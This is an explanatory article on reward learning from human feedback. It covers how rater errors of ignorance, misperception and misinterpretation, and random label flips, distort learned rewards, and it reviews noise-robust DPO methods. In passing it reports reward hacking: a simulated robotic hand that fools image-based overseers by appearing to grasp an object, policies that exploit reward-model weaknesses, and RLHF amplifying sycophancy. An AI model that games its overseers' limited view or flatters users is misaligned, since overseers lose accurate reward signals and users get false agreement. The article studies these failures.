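# Modeling the specific errors of human overseers when learning from their feedback

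## How a reward is learned from human judgements

Reward learning is a family of methods for training AI systems on what people judge to be good behaviour. Developers collect choices, ratings or demonstrations from people, infer a reward function from them, and train a system to score highly on that function. A reward function assigns a number to behaviour, such as a move in a game, a robot's path across a room or a chatbot's answer. The people whose judgements are used in training are called overseers, and the reward function represents what they want. For large language models, the overseers are often paid raters who label examples in bulk. Some of their labels are wrong, and any method for inferring the reward must include an assumption about how these errors arise.

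### Rewards, policies and demonstrations

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, using a reward. The system acts according to a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and the training algorithm changes the policy to increase the total reward. In a game, the rules define the reward. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of chess, where a win counts 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe language models in the same terms, with the text so far as the situation, the next word or word fragment as the action, and the model itself as the policy. The reward is missing, however, because there are no rules for scoring an answer's helpfulness.

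Writing a reward function by hand is hard for physical tasks too. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. The reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and one that only approximates the task will often produce behaviour that scores well but leaves the table dirty.

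One way around this is to have a person demonstrate the task. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines inverse reinforcement learning as the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced it in 2000. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that if a system copies the person's actions directly instead, small errors add up until it reaches situations the demonstrator never showed. A reward function can still rank the options in those situations. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where researchers inferred a route-preference function with 360 million parameters from 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

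However, behaviour alone does not determine the reward. A reward function that gives every route the same score makes every route optimal, so it fits any set of trips perfectly. Early methods looked for a reward under which the demonstration scored higher than every alternative by a clear margin. According to Rawat and Rust, Brian Ziebart and colleagues objected in 2010 that real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor, and that people respond to things the observer has not measured. Later methods therefore give each possible choice a probability instead of assuming that people always choose the best one.

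### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on the fact that people can often recognise good behaviour that they could not produce. For example, hardly anyone could make a simulated one-legged robot do a backflip by controlling its joints, but most people can say which of two attempts looks more like a backflip.

Christiano and colleagues popularised the method that is now standard. Their overseers watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and marked one clip as better, both as equally good, or the pair as impossible to compare. The researchers dropped the pairs that overseers could not compare. A neural network fitted a reward function to the remaining answers, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trained the policy on the predicted reward. These steps ran at the same time, so overseers kept judging new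 clips as the policy improved. A robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of one person's time.

The steps for a language model are much the same. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) lists them as collecting feedback, fitting a reward model and optimising the policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives a typical piece of feedback from a public dataset, in which a rater compares two models' answers to the question of who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma"; the other names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source. The rater prefers the second answer. The label records only that choice, not the reason for it, so it would be the same whether the rater knew the president's name or just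 liked the more careful tone.

The reward model is trained on many such choices. It is often a language model whose output layer has been replaced with one that gives a single number. The optimisation step then adjusts the policy to raise the predicted reward, while a penalty keeps it close to the model it started from. Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the policy may drift far enough to exploit weaknesses in the reward model.

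### From choices to numbers

The usual link between a hidden reward and a visible choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two options. If they are equal, the person chooses A half the time. A gap of 1 in A's favour raises that to 73 per cent, and a gap of 3 raises it to 95 per cent. Only the gap affects the prediction, so adding ten to every reward changes nothing, and comparisons can reveal differences in reward but not its absolute level.

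The Boltzmann model extends the idea to any number of options:

P(choice) ∝ exp(β × reward)

The probability of choosing an option is the exponential of β times its reward, divided by the sum of the same exponentials for all the options. The rationality coefficient β sets how closely choices follow reward. When β is zero, the person chooses at random; as β grows, the person chooses the best option nearly every time. With two options, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry with the reward gap multiplied by β. The model therefore uses a single number to represent every way in which choices depart from reward.

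Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use the Boltzmann formula to model very different kinds of evidence as choices. A comparison is a choice between two options shown to the person, and a demonstration is a choice among all the paths the person could have taken. Switching a robot off is also a choice, because the person could have left it running. RLHF and much of inverse reinforcement learning therefore share the same assumption about how people choose.

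Fitting the reward is commonly a matter of maximum likelihood: the learner picks the reward function under which the recorded answers were most probable. Suppose ten raters compare answers A and B, and eight choose A. Write d for the gap r(A) − r(B). Under Bradley-Terry the probability of that run of answers is σ(d)^8 × (1 − σ(d))^2, which takes these values:

| Gap d | Predicted share choosing A | Probability of the ten answers |
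|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 0.00001 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.0010 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.0059 |
| 1.39 | 80% | 0.0067 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.0015 |

The peak lies where the predicted share equals the observed one, at d = ln 4, or about 1.39. With many pairs, the learner multiplies the probabilities (in practice it adds their logarithms) and adjusts the whole reward function at once. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) points out that in real datasets, unlike in this example, a given answer typically appears in only one comparison. The reward model therefore has to generalise from similar answers.

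### The error model inside the likelihood

The Bradley-Terry formula also assumes that raters make mistakes at a certain rate. If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, the formula predicts that the rater will choose B 27 per cent of the time. This is an example of an error model, an assumption about how a person's judgements depend on the true reward and depart from it. Every method that fits a reward to human choices contains an error model, because computing the likelihood of a choice requires assuming how often a person with a given reward picks the worse option. Assuming that people never err is also an error model. It corresponds to letting β go to infinity, which Jeon and colleagues show turns each choice into a hard constraint that the chosen option has at least as much reward as every other.

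Sun and colleagues complain that influential papers on training from preferences did not state what must be true of raters for Bradley-Terry to apply. They state their own assumption, that the chance of a correct label rises with the gap in true reward, from one half up to certainty. Christiano and colleagues explicitly modified the plain formula by assuming a 10 per cent chance that the overseer answers at random, reasoning that people make mistakes at some constant rate even when the better option is obvious. Half of those random answers are correct by chance, so the error rate in their model never falls below 5 per cent, whereas under plain Bradley-Terry it approaches zero as the gap widens.

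The choice between these models changes the estimated reward gap. With the 10 per cent allowance, the predicted share for A is 0.9σ(d) + 0.05. If A receives eight votes out of ten, then σ(d) = 0.83 and the gap is 1.61, compared with 1.39 under plain Bradley-Terry. Since the votes are the same, the extra 0.22 comes entirely from the assumption about error.

The 27 per cent may not be mistakes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) treats Boltzmann choice as a model of people failing to optimise their true reward. Rawat and Rust explain that economists reach the same kind of formula by assuming that people choose optimally and that the apparent randomness comes from influences the observer cannot see. The formula fits both explanations because they can give identical probabilities for a single choice.

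However, all of these models (with β above zero) share a stronger assumption, which is that the rater picks the worse option in any pair at most half the time. If most raters prefer the worse of two answers, a learner that fits one of these models to the votes will therefore give that answer the higher reward.

### Random and systematic error

Errors in raters' labels can be random, with no consistent direction, or systematic, recurring in the same direction in the same kind of case. Systematic errors can occur, for example, because raters lack relevant knowledge, cannot see part of what the system did, or misread the question.

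For example, a user might state a false belief, which answer A agrees with and answer B corrects. If B's true reward is higher by 1, raters whose only errors are the random ones in the Bradley-Terry formula will choose A 27 per cent of the time. A's share will usually fall between 18 and 36 per cent in a sample of 100 labels, and between 26 and 28 per cent in a sample of 10,000, so the estimated reward gap approaches the true one as labels accumulate. If raters also favour agreement strongly enough to add 2 to A's apparent reward, they will choose A 73 per cent of the time. The estimate from 10,000 labels will then be very precise but have the wrong sign, because it approaches a gap of 1 in A's favour.

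Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) make the same distinction in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, which proposes, but does not measure, a shift in raters' preferences under stressful working conditions. Errors that are independent between raters and centred on a stable target average out as the dataset grows. A persistent shift in one direction remains after averaging, even when every rater works alone. Quality checks based on agreement can also miss it, since raters with the same bias agree with one another. The task itself may cause such a shift. Casper and colleagues note that asking people to select text that satisfies certain constraints can make them prefer evasive answers.

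*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a version of this for sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse a user's false belief. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and preferences that the reward model can match exactly, so any error in the learned reward comes from the raters. Under these assumptions, the learned reward favours agreeing answers on average if and only if the raters' log-odds of choosing an agreeing answer over a correcting one are positive on average. A simple majority for agreement is not enough, because a few comparisons that the correcting answer wins overwhelmingly can outweigh many that it narrowly loses.

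### Optimisation and overrated behaviour

Optimisation makes overrated answers more common than they were in the starting model, which increases the harm they can do. Under the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the best policy multiplies that model's probability of each answer by exp(k × reward), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Here k is the strength of optimisation, which grows as the penalty weakens. Suppose the starting model agrees with a false belief 20 per cent of the time, and the learned reward is 1 higher for every agreeing answer than for every correcting one. With no change in the raters' bias, the trained model agrees 40 per cent of the time at k = 1, 83 per cent at k = 3 and 97 per cent at k = 5.

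Shapira and colleagues looked for this pattern in real reward models. They took factual questions, added a user's wrong suggestion or a challenge to the model's answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. They then had a language model write N answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where agreeing responses had scored higher, and less sycophantic where correcting responses had. This is good evidence that optimisation amplifies whatever bias the reward has. It is weaker evidence about raters, because a reward model fitted to limited data also has faults of its own, and the experiment did not separate these from the raters' errors.

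Collecting new labels during training can repair some of these faults. When Christiano and colleagues took all their comparisons from the start of training, the learned reward captured only part of the video game Pong, and the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without ever scoring, which produced endless rallies. Comparisons gathered throughout training can correct this, because an overseer who watches such a rally can see the problem. More labels from the same viewpoint would not have helped in a case that Casper and colleagues describe. Researchers trained a simulated robotic hand to grasp an object, using feedback from people who saw only flat images of the scene. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, where it looked as if it were reaching the target, so further feedback from those images would have kept rewarding that position.

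## Three kinds of error behind the same wrong label

The raters who rewarded the simulated robotic hand could not see that it had not reached the object. A rater who approves a false statement about history may have read all of it but not known the history. Both errors are systematic and produce a label that favours the worse behaviour, but they arise at different points between the system's behaviour and the recorded label.

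### Where each error enters

That path has five stages. The system behaves in some way. The overseer observes all or part of the behaviour, forms a belief about what the system did and how well, and applies a criterion, which is the standard they think they are being asked to judge by. Then they record a label.

Ignorance affects the step from observation to belief. The overseer sees the behaviour but lacks the knowledge to judge it. Someone comparing two electricians' work may see every wire and still not know which job is safe, so they pick the neater one. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) gives the example of a mathematical proof that a person can read in full without being able to tell whether it is correct. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people checking machine-written summaries missed more than half of the critical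 errors, even with no time limit.

Misperception is a false belief about what the system did, and it often starts with an incomplete observation. A house buyer looks at a freshly painted wall and believes it is dry because the paint covers the damp. A builder looking at the same wall might believe the same thing, so expertise gives limited protection. Developers can also cause misperception when they prepare the data. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) reports an interview with a researcher who had collected websites' terms of service for crowdworkers to rate for clarity. Stripping out the web formatting would have made the text easier to read, but also removed the bold type, font sizes and colours that affect how clear the terms are.

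Misinterpretation occurs when the overseer judges by one criterion and the learner treats the label as a judgment by another. In *When Do Misunderstandings Matter?*, Schober and colleagues (2018) found that people understand even the question "Have you smoked more than 100 cigarettes?" in very different ways. For example, one person might count a few puffs of a friend's cigarette and another might not. Instructions to raters are often vaguer. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third.

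The same mismatch can arise even when every rater reads the instructions correctly. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) discusses a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which raters compared some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. A developer who trains one reward model on all of these comparisons treats them as if raters had used the same criterion throughout.

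### Other divisions and borderline cases

This division doesn't come from any single paper, and other writers divide the errors differently. Casper and colleagues separate careless mistakes, partial observability (the overseer sees only part of what happened), tasks that are too hard to judge, and cases where the system misleads the overseer. Lang and Forré distinguish an overseer who lacks access to the behaviour from one who lacks the capacity to assess it, but their belief model represents both problems with a single function. *Survey questions about party competence* divides answering a survey question into comprehension, retrieval, judgement and response.

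Harvey and colleagues reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and identified five sources of problems: annotators who do not follow the instructions, ambiguous instructions, data that lack the necessary information, judgements that depend on personal values, and annotators from the wrong population, such as an AI model answering in place of people. None of the five quite fits a careful annotator who has clear instructions and complete data but does not know enough to judge correctly. Reward learning needs to account for this kind of annotator, because AI systems can produce proofs and code that their overseers cannot check.

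Some errors fit more than one description. A rushed rater who skips the second half of an answer has in effect seen only part of it, and Casper and colleagues note that limits on time and attention can act as partial observability. If the same rater reads everything but has no time to look up a disputed fact, the error is closer to ignorance. A rater swayed by style is harder to classify. They may treat fluent writing as a sign of accuracy and so form a false belief about the content, they may have taken "better" to mean "better written", or they may just care about style. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* observes that reward models often give more weight to an answer's length, or to its agreement with the user, than to factual correctness, a pattern that any of these explanations could produce.

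Plain slips are noise, because a rater who presses the wrong key or briefly loses attention errs in no consistent direction. Inconsistency in general is common. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) cites a finding that annotators gave inconsistent responses around 25 per cent of the time across four language tasks.

Some writers use "noise" more broadly. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) applies it to unclear guidelines as well as lapses of attention, although an unclear guideline may push most raters the same way. Inconsistent raters can also lean in one direction. In an analysis of two datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts and moved mean ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. They conclude that the inconsistency has a direction, but random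 answers could explain part of the shift, because they pull the average towards the middle of a bounded scale.

### A worked example

Suppose the true reward gives an answer 2 points for being correct and 1 point for being polished. Answer A is correct but plain, so its reward is 2. Answer B is wrong but polished, so its reward is 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a sound judge prefers A with probability σ(2 − 1) = σ(1) = 0.731.

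Three other judges share these values and are just as prone to random mistakes, but each has a further fault. The first cannot tell which answer is correct and gives each an even chance, so each earns 1 point in expectation. The second believes both answers are correct because the display cut off the mistake in B. The third thought the question was about style and counts only polish.

| Judge | Apparent reward of A | Apparent reward of B | Gap | Chance of choosing A |
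|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 2 | 1 | 1 | 73.1% |
| Cannot tell which answer is correct (ignorance) | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | −1 | 26.9% |
| Did not see the mistake in B (misperception) | 2 | 2 + 1 = 3 | −1 | 26.9% |
| Took the question to be about style (misinterpretation) | 0 | 1 | −1 | 26.9% |

For all three faulty judges, correctness no longer separates the answers, so polish decides.

Suppose 70 per cent of the judgements in a dataset are faulty, in any mixture of the three kinds. A then wins 0.3 × 0.731 + 0.7 × 0.269 = 0.408 of the comparisons. A learner that pools the labels and fits the Bradley-Terry model estimates the gap as ln(0.408 / 0.592), or about −0.37, so it ranks B above A.

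The estimated gap stays negative for any positive rationality coefficient β. It is −0.75 if β is 0.5 and −0.19 if β is 2. Assuming that 10 per cent of answers are random, as Christiano and colleagues did, gives −0.42, which is slightly further from the truth than the estimate without that assumption.

Random slips would have done less damage. If the same 70 per cent of judgements were coin tosses, A would win 57 per cent of the comparisons. The learner would estimate the gap as 0.28 instead of 1 but still rank A first. Modelling errors as generic noise is therefore reasonable for slips, but it gives the wrong ranking when most judgements share a fault that favours B.

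B can win most comparisons even when only a minority of the judgements are faulty. If polish is worth 1.5 points, A is still the better answer, but sound judges choose it only 62 per cent of the time and faulty judges 18 per cent. B then wins most comparisons once about 28 per cent of the judgements are faulty.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, which covers irrationality, mixed criteria and differences between people. They prove that, given unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, a Bradley-Terry learner trained on pooled labels ranks the options by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an option beats each of the others.

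### What the labels leave open

A developer who sees A win 41 per cent of the time cannot tell whether ignorance, misperception or misinterpretation is responsible, because all three predict the same choices on this pair. The developer may not even suspect an error, since sound judges would choose A just as often if B really were better by 0.37.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove a related limit for anonymous labels when raters must choose one of two options. If the labels split evenly, every rater may be wavering, half may firmly prefer one option and half the other, or nobody may have a preference. Collecting more such labels would not distinguish these cases, because the labels determine only the average preference. Asking the same rater twice would reveal firm preferences, and letting raters abstain would reveal who has none.

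In the example of A and B, the cause could remain unknown even with both of these additions. The three faulty judges prefer B to the same degree, so their repeated answers would follow the same pattern, and they might abstain equally often. Consistency also doesn't guarantee a sound label. Ghafouri and colleagues note that a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" can give very stable answers that reflect a genuine preference about something other than what the developer meant to measure.

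Other evidence can separate the causes. For example, errors from ignorance should disappear on subjects the raters know well, while errors from misreading the question would remain. A learner could also recover the true weights of 2 and 1 if it had information on which judges could tell whether an answer was correct.

### Error and honest disagreement

The 41 per cent could also arise without any error. Perhaps 70 per cent of the raters care about polish and not about correctness, as people might when choosing a joke for a wedding speech. Their labels would match those of the faulty judges exactly, but they would stand by them after learning which answer was correct and what the question meant, whereas the faulty judges would change theirs. An error model should correct only the labels that raters would change, because removing honest disagreement replaces the raters' values with the developer's.

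*VariErr NLI* (2024) uses a practical version of this test. Annotators labeled how one sentence relates to another, explained their labels, and later checked the explanations, including their own. These checks can distinguish labels that their own annotators reject on reflection from differing labels that are each defensible.

Much of the disagreement in real preference data seems to be defensible. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets of about 10,000 and 12,000 pairs of answers, each pair judged by several raters. Raters' preferences diverged on 39 per cent of the pairs in one dataset and 24 per cent in the other. The researchers read samples of these diverging pairs and assigned causes, often more than one to a pair. Answer length was a cause in 38 and 44 per cent of the sampled pairs, respectively. Mistakes or other defects in an answer were a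 cause in 14 and 24 per cent.

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports that fewer than 25 per cent of such disagreements in the same datasets are purely annotation errors. The causes that Zhang and colleagues assigned may support that figure less than they appear to, because taste and error can both contribute to a disagreement. A rater who preferred the longer answer may have liked the detail, missed a mistake in it, or both.

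Whether a dissenting label is an error also depends on the raters' role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes three possibilities:

- Raters may extend the designers' own judgement to cases that the designers have no time for. A rater who prefers B out of a sincere love of polish has then made an error, and the designers can treat disagreement as noise.
- Raters may provide evidence. If the evidence concerns a fact, a majority vote is defensible. If it concerns a community's standards, the spread of opinion is part of what the designers want to know.
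- Raters may have authority as representatives of the public, so that their judgements help to set the standard. The designers then need a fair way to settle disagreements, and cannot dismiss a label because they dislike the values behind it.

Ignorance and misperception can be errors in all three roles, since a representative of the public can also overlook a mistake that would have changed their vote.

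## Errors as random label flips

The simplest error model assumes that the overseer judges correctly and that the recorded label is then flipped at random with a fixed probability, whatever the content. Dana Angluin and Philip Laird introduced this model in 1988 for learning from examples in general. Whether a learner can correct for the flips depends on whether the flip rate is the same for every label, differs between kinds of label, or varies from item to item.

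### One flip rate for every label

Suppose sound judges prefer answer A to answer B 80 per cent of the time, and each label then flips with probability ρ = 0.2. This is symmetric noise, because votes for A and votes for B flip equally often. A recorded vote for A is either a vote for A that survived or a vote for B that flipped, so A's recorded share is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. In general:

observed rate = (1 − 2ρ) × true rate + ρ

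A developer who knows ρ can run the formula backwards and recover the true rate as (0.68 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.8.

The flips multiply every preference's distance from an even split by the same factor, 1 − 2ρ, which is 0.6 here. While ρ is below one half, every majority preference stays the same, and pairs with larger true majorities still have larger observed ones. At one half the labels are random, and above it the observed majorities are reversed. Symmetric flips can have little effect even without correction. In *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013), an ordinary classifier on a small two-dimensional test dataset scored 90.8 per cent when it learned from clean labels and 88.5 per cent when 40 per cent of the labels had flipped.

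The sizes of the rewards do change. A plain Bradley-Terry fit to the 68 per cent gives a gap of 0.75, when the true gap is 1.39. Larger gaps shrink more, because the observed rate can never exceed 80 per cent, and a true gap of 3 comes out as 1.22. This can matter when a learner adds up several faults. If a factual error lowers the reward by 3 points and a clumsy passage lowers it by 1.39, one factual error is worse than two clumsy passages. The shrunken estimates are 1.22 for the factual error and 1.51 for the two clumsy passages, so the learner ranks them the other way round.

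The 10 per cent allowance that Christiano and colleagues made for random answers is symmetric noise with ρ = 0.05.

### Different rates for different labels

Raters may err more often in one direction than the other. For example, raters who mark single answers as acceptable or unacceptable might wrongly reject 10 per cent of the acceptable answers but wrongly accept 40 per cent of the unacceptable ones. This is class-conditional noise, in which the flip rate depends only on the true label.

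If an answer has probability η of being acceptable, these raters approve it with probability 0.5η + 0.4. An answer with only a 30 per cent chance of being acceptable therefore gets approval 55 per cent of the time. Most labels for this answer are misleading, even though both flip rates are below one half. Approval rises with η, so it still ranks answers correctly, but the developer should raise the cut-off from 50 to 65 per cent approval, which is the rate for an answer with an even chance of being acceptable.

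Natarajan and colleagues showed how to correct the training itself. A classifier learns by minimising a loss, a penalty for predictions that fit the labels badly. Write L₊ for the loss of a prediction if the label is "acceptable" and L₋ for its loss if the label is "unacceptable". Let ρ₊ and ρ₋ be the chances that a truly acceptable and a truly unacceptable answer get the wrong label. The corrected losses are:

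- for a recorded "acceptable": ((1 − ρ₋) × L₊ − ρ₊ × L₋) / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)
- for a recorded "unacceptable": ((1 − ρ₊) × L₋ − ρ₋ × L₊) / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

For example, let L₊ be 0.2 and L₋ be 1.7. With the rates above, the corrected losses are −0.1 and 2.9. If the answer is acceptable, the learner sees the first value 90 per cent of the time and the second 10 per cent of the time, so the average is 0.9 × (−0.1) + 0.1 × 2.9 = 0.2, the same loss the clean label would have given. The correction is unbiased in this sense for any bounded loss, provided that the two flip rates sum to less than 1.

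In pairwise comparisons, the two classes are "the first option wins" and "the second option wins", so class-conditional noise describes raters who lean towards whichever option they see first. Developers can easily remedy this by shuffling the order, which turns the lean into symmetric noise at the average of the two flip rates.

*Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza et al., 2016) extends the method to any number of classes. The flip rates form a noise transition matrix T, whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that an item of true class i gets label j. For the raters above, the rows are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.6). *Backward correction* multiplies the losses by the inverse of T, which generalises the two formulas above. *Forward correction* keeps the loss function unchanged and uses T to convert the model's predicted class probabilities into label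 probabilities before comparing them with the labels. For example, a predicted 30 per cent chance that an answer is acceptable becomes a 55 per cent chance that a rater approves it. With unlimited data, both methods lead to the same model as clean labels would.

### Estimating the flip rates

Developers rarely know the flip rates. Natarajan and colleagues tried several values and kept those that worked best on held-out data, whose labels were also noisy. Patrini and colleagues used "perfect examples", items that belong to a class with certainty. All the variation in such an item's labels comes from flips, so its label frequencies give one row of T. To find these items without true labels, they trained a network on the noisy labels and, for each class, took an item to which the network gave that label with very high probability.

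They tested both corrections by flipping labels between similar classes, such as cats and dogs. The results for forward correction show how much depends on the estimate of T:

| Task and flip rate | No correction | T known | T estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 60% for some digits | 53.0% | 97.3% | 64.9% |
| Film reviews, 40% one way and 5% the other | 71.4% | 84.7% | 84.2% |
| Photographs in 10 categories, 60% for some categories | 53.6% | 87.6% | 77.6% |
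| Photographs in 100 categories, 60% | 17.1% | 68.4% | 15.9% |

Training with the true matrix keeps accuracy close to its level on clean labels. Using an estimated matrix instead recovers anywhere from none to nearly all of the accuracy lost to label flips.

A test on real errors gave a smaller gain. The researchers used a million photographs of clothing with unreliable labels, and estimated T from a subset that also had checked labels. Forward correction raised accuracy from 68.9 to 69.8 per cent. Training on 50,000 clean labels alone did better, reaching 75.2 per cent. Starting from the corrected model and then training on the clean labels gave 80.4 per cent, so the noisy labels were still useful.

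Both ways of estimating the rates can miss systematic errors. If nearly every rater approves a kind of polished but false answer, a network trained on their labels will confidently predict approval for it. The method may then select such an answer as its perfect example and produce an estimated error rate near zero. Held-out labels from the same raters contain the same mistake, so they would not reveal it either.

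### Flip rates that depend on the item

In instance-dependent noise, each item x has its own flip rate ρ(x). This covers raters who err more on long answers or difficult subjects, and errors that become rarer as the reward gap grows. Patrini and colleagues note that some noise of this kind leaves the best possible classifier unchanged, so a flexible enough model with enough data can still find it. This requires ρ(x) to be below one half for every item, because otherwise the majority label is wrong for some items.

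A learner can rank options wrongly even when every flip rate is below one half. Suppose raters compare answers A and B with a third answer, C, but not with each other. Sound judges would prefer A to C 90 per cent of the time and B to C 70 per cent of the time, so A is the best answer. A is long and technical, and its comparisons flip at a rate of 0.4, while B is short and its comparisons flip at a rate of 0.05. The recorded choices then favour A over C 58 per cent of the time and B over C 68 per cent of the time, so a Bradley-Terry learner ranks B above A. Correcting both figures with the average flip rate of 0.225 gives 65 per cent for A and 83 per cent for B, which still ranks B first.

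The learner also cannot recover the flip rates without further assumptions, because each pair supplies only one observed rate from which to find both the true rate and the flip rate ρ. An observed 68 per cent fits a true rate of 80 per cent with ρ = 0.2, a true rate of 70 per cent with ρ = 0.05, and a true rate of 20 per cent with ρ = 0.8. More labels would make the 68 per cent estimate more precise but would not favour any of the three explanations.

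Ignorance, misperception and misinterpretation all tend to produce flip rates of this kind. In the earlier example, 70 per cent of the judgements ignored correctness, so the wrong but polished answer beat the correct but plain one. The effective flip rate for that pair is 0.7. When the correct answer is also the polished one, the same judges have an effective flip rate of only 0.17, because their preference for polish favours the right answer.

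A standard correction makes the first of these cases worse because it moves each observed rate further from one half. The true reward gap is 1, but if the developer assumes that 20 per cent of all labels flip at random, the estimated gap goes from −0.37 to −0.64.

### Noise-robust preference training

Researchers have applied these corrections mostly to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a 2023 method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO inverts the earlier rule that the best policy multiplies the starting model's probabilities by exp(k × reward). It defines an answer's reward as 1/k times the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's probability under the model being trained and its probability under the starting model. It then puts this reward into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the model to make the recorded choices likely.

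Plain DPO treats every label as correct. In 2023, Eric Mitchell proposed conservative DPO, which uses label smoothing. It counts each label as a fraction 1 − ρ of a vote for the recorded winner and a fraction ρ of a vote for the loser. This stops the model from becoming almost certain about a pair because of a single label. But smoothing does not undo the flips, and Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) point out in *Provably Robust DPO* that it biases the loss. They use the unbiased loss for symmetric noise instead.

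The difference is easy to see on the pair with a true rate of 80 per cent and ρ = 0.2. With unlimited labels, the three losses lead to these estimates:

| Loss | Fitted share for A | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 68% | 0.75 |
| Label smoothing | 61% | 0.44 |
| Unbiased loss | 80% | 1.39 |

Smoothing shrinks a preference that the flips have already shrunk. All three losses rank A first.

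Chowdhury and colleagues assume that every label flips with the same known probability ρ, which is below one half. Under further assumptions about the model and the data, they prove that their method needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ρ)² times as many comparisons as DPO needs with clean labels. That is 2.8 times as many at ρ = 0.2 and 25 times as many at ρ = 0.4.

The researchers first tested the method on a task with a known reward. A language model wrote film reviews, a sentiment classifier scored how positive they were, and the researchers flipped 40 per cent of the 10,000 training comparisons at random. The average score was 0.88 with plain DPO, 0.83 with smoothing and 0.99 with the unbiased loss, the same as plain DPO achieved on clean data. The correction also raised the score from 0.78 to 0.94 when they trained a separate reward model and then optimised the policy against it.

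These flips matched the method's assumption exactly. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, where nobody knows the true flip rate, the gain was smaller. The researchers tried four rates and found that 0.1 worked best. As judged by another language model, the unbiased loss improved on the starting model by 24 per cent, plain DPO by 22 per cent and smoothing by 18 per cent. For a larger model, the improvements were 51, 46 and 39 per cent.

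*PORT* (2026) groups later variants by whether they smooth the labels, filter out doubtful pairs or give such pairs less weight. Dr. DPO, from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), is one of the reweighting methods. Most tests of these methods still flip labels at random. In *TUR-DPO* (2026), for instance, plain DPO's win rate on school mathematics problems fell from 58.7 per cent with clean labels to 42.1 per cent with 30 per cent of labels flipped. The win rate of a variant that gives uncertain pairs less weight fell from 62.8 to 51.3 per cent, so its lead over plain DPO grew from 4 points to 9.

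Results change when flips follow a pattern. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compares random flips with flips chosen by answer length, which make the labels favour shorter answers. When 20 per cent or more of the labels were flipped by length, Dr. DPO did worse than plain DPO. The paper's own method held up better. It does not model the noise explicitly, but reduces the influence of pairs whose ranking is fragile.

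*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) estimates a flip probability for each pair of answers from their lengths, how predictable the text is to the language model, and the gap between their implicit rewards. The method uses this probability for forward correction, and can reverse a label when the estimated flip probability exceeds one half. It trains the flip model and the language model together, alternating updates between them.

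In the experiments, a simulated error process chose which labels to flip. With 40 per cent of the labels in the UltraFeedback dataset flipped, a small model trained with plain DPO picked the better answer in clean test pairs 52 per cent of the time, which is close to guessing. Label smoothing reached 54 per cent, the unbiased loss with a single rate 48 per cent, and the new method 71 per cent. The new method also did best with an 8-billion-parameter model, reaching 79 per cent, compared with about 64 to 66 per cent for the other three.

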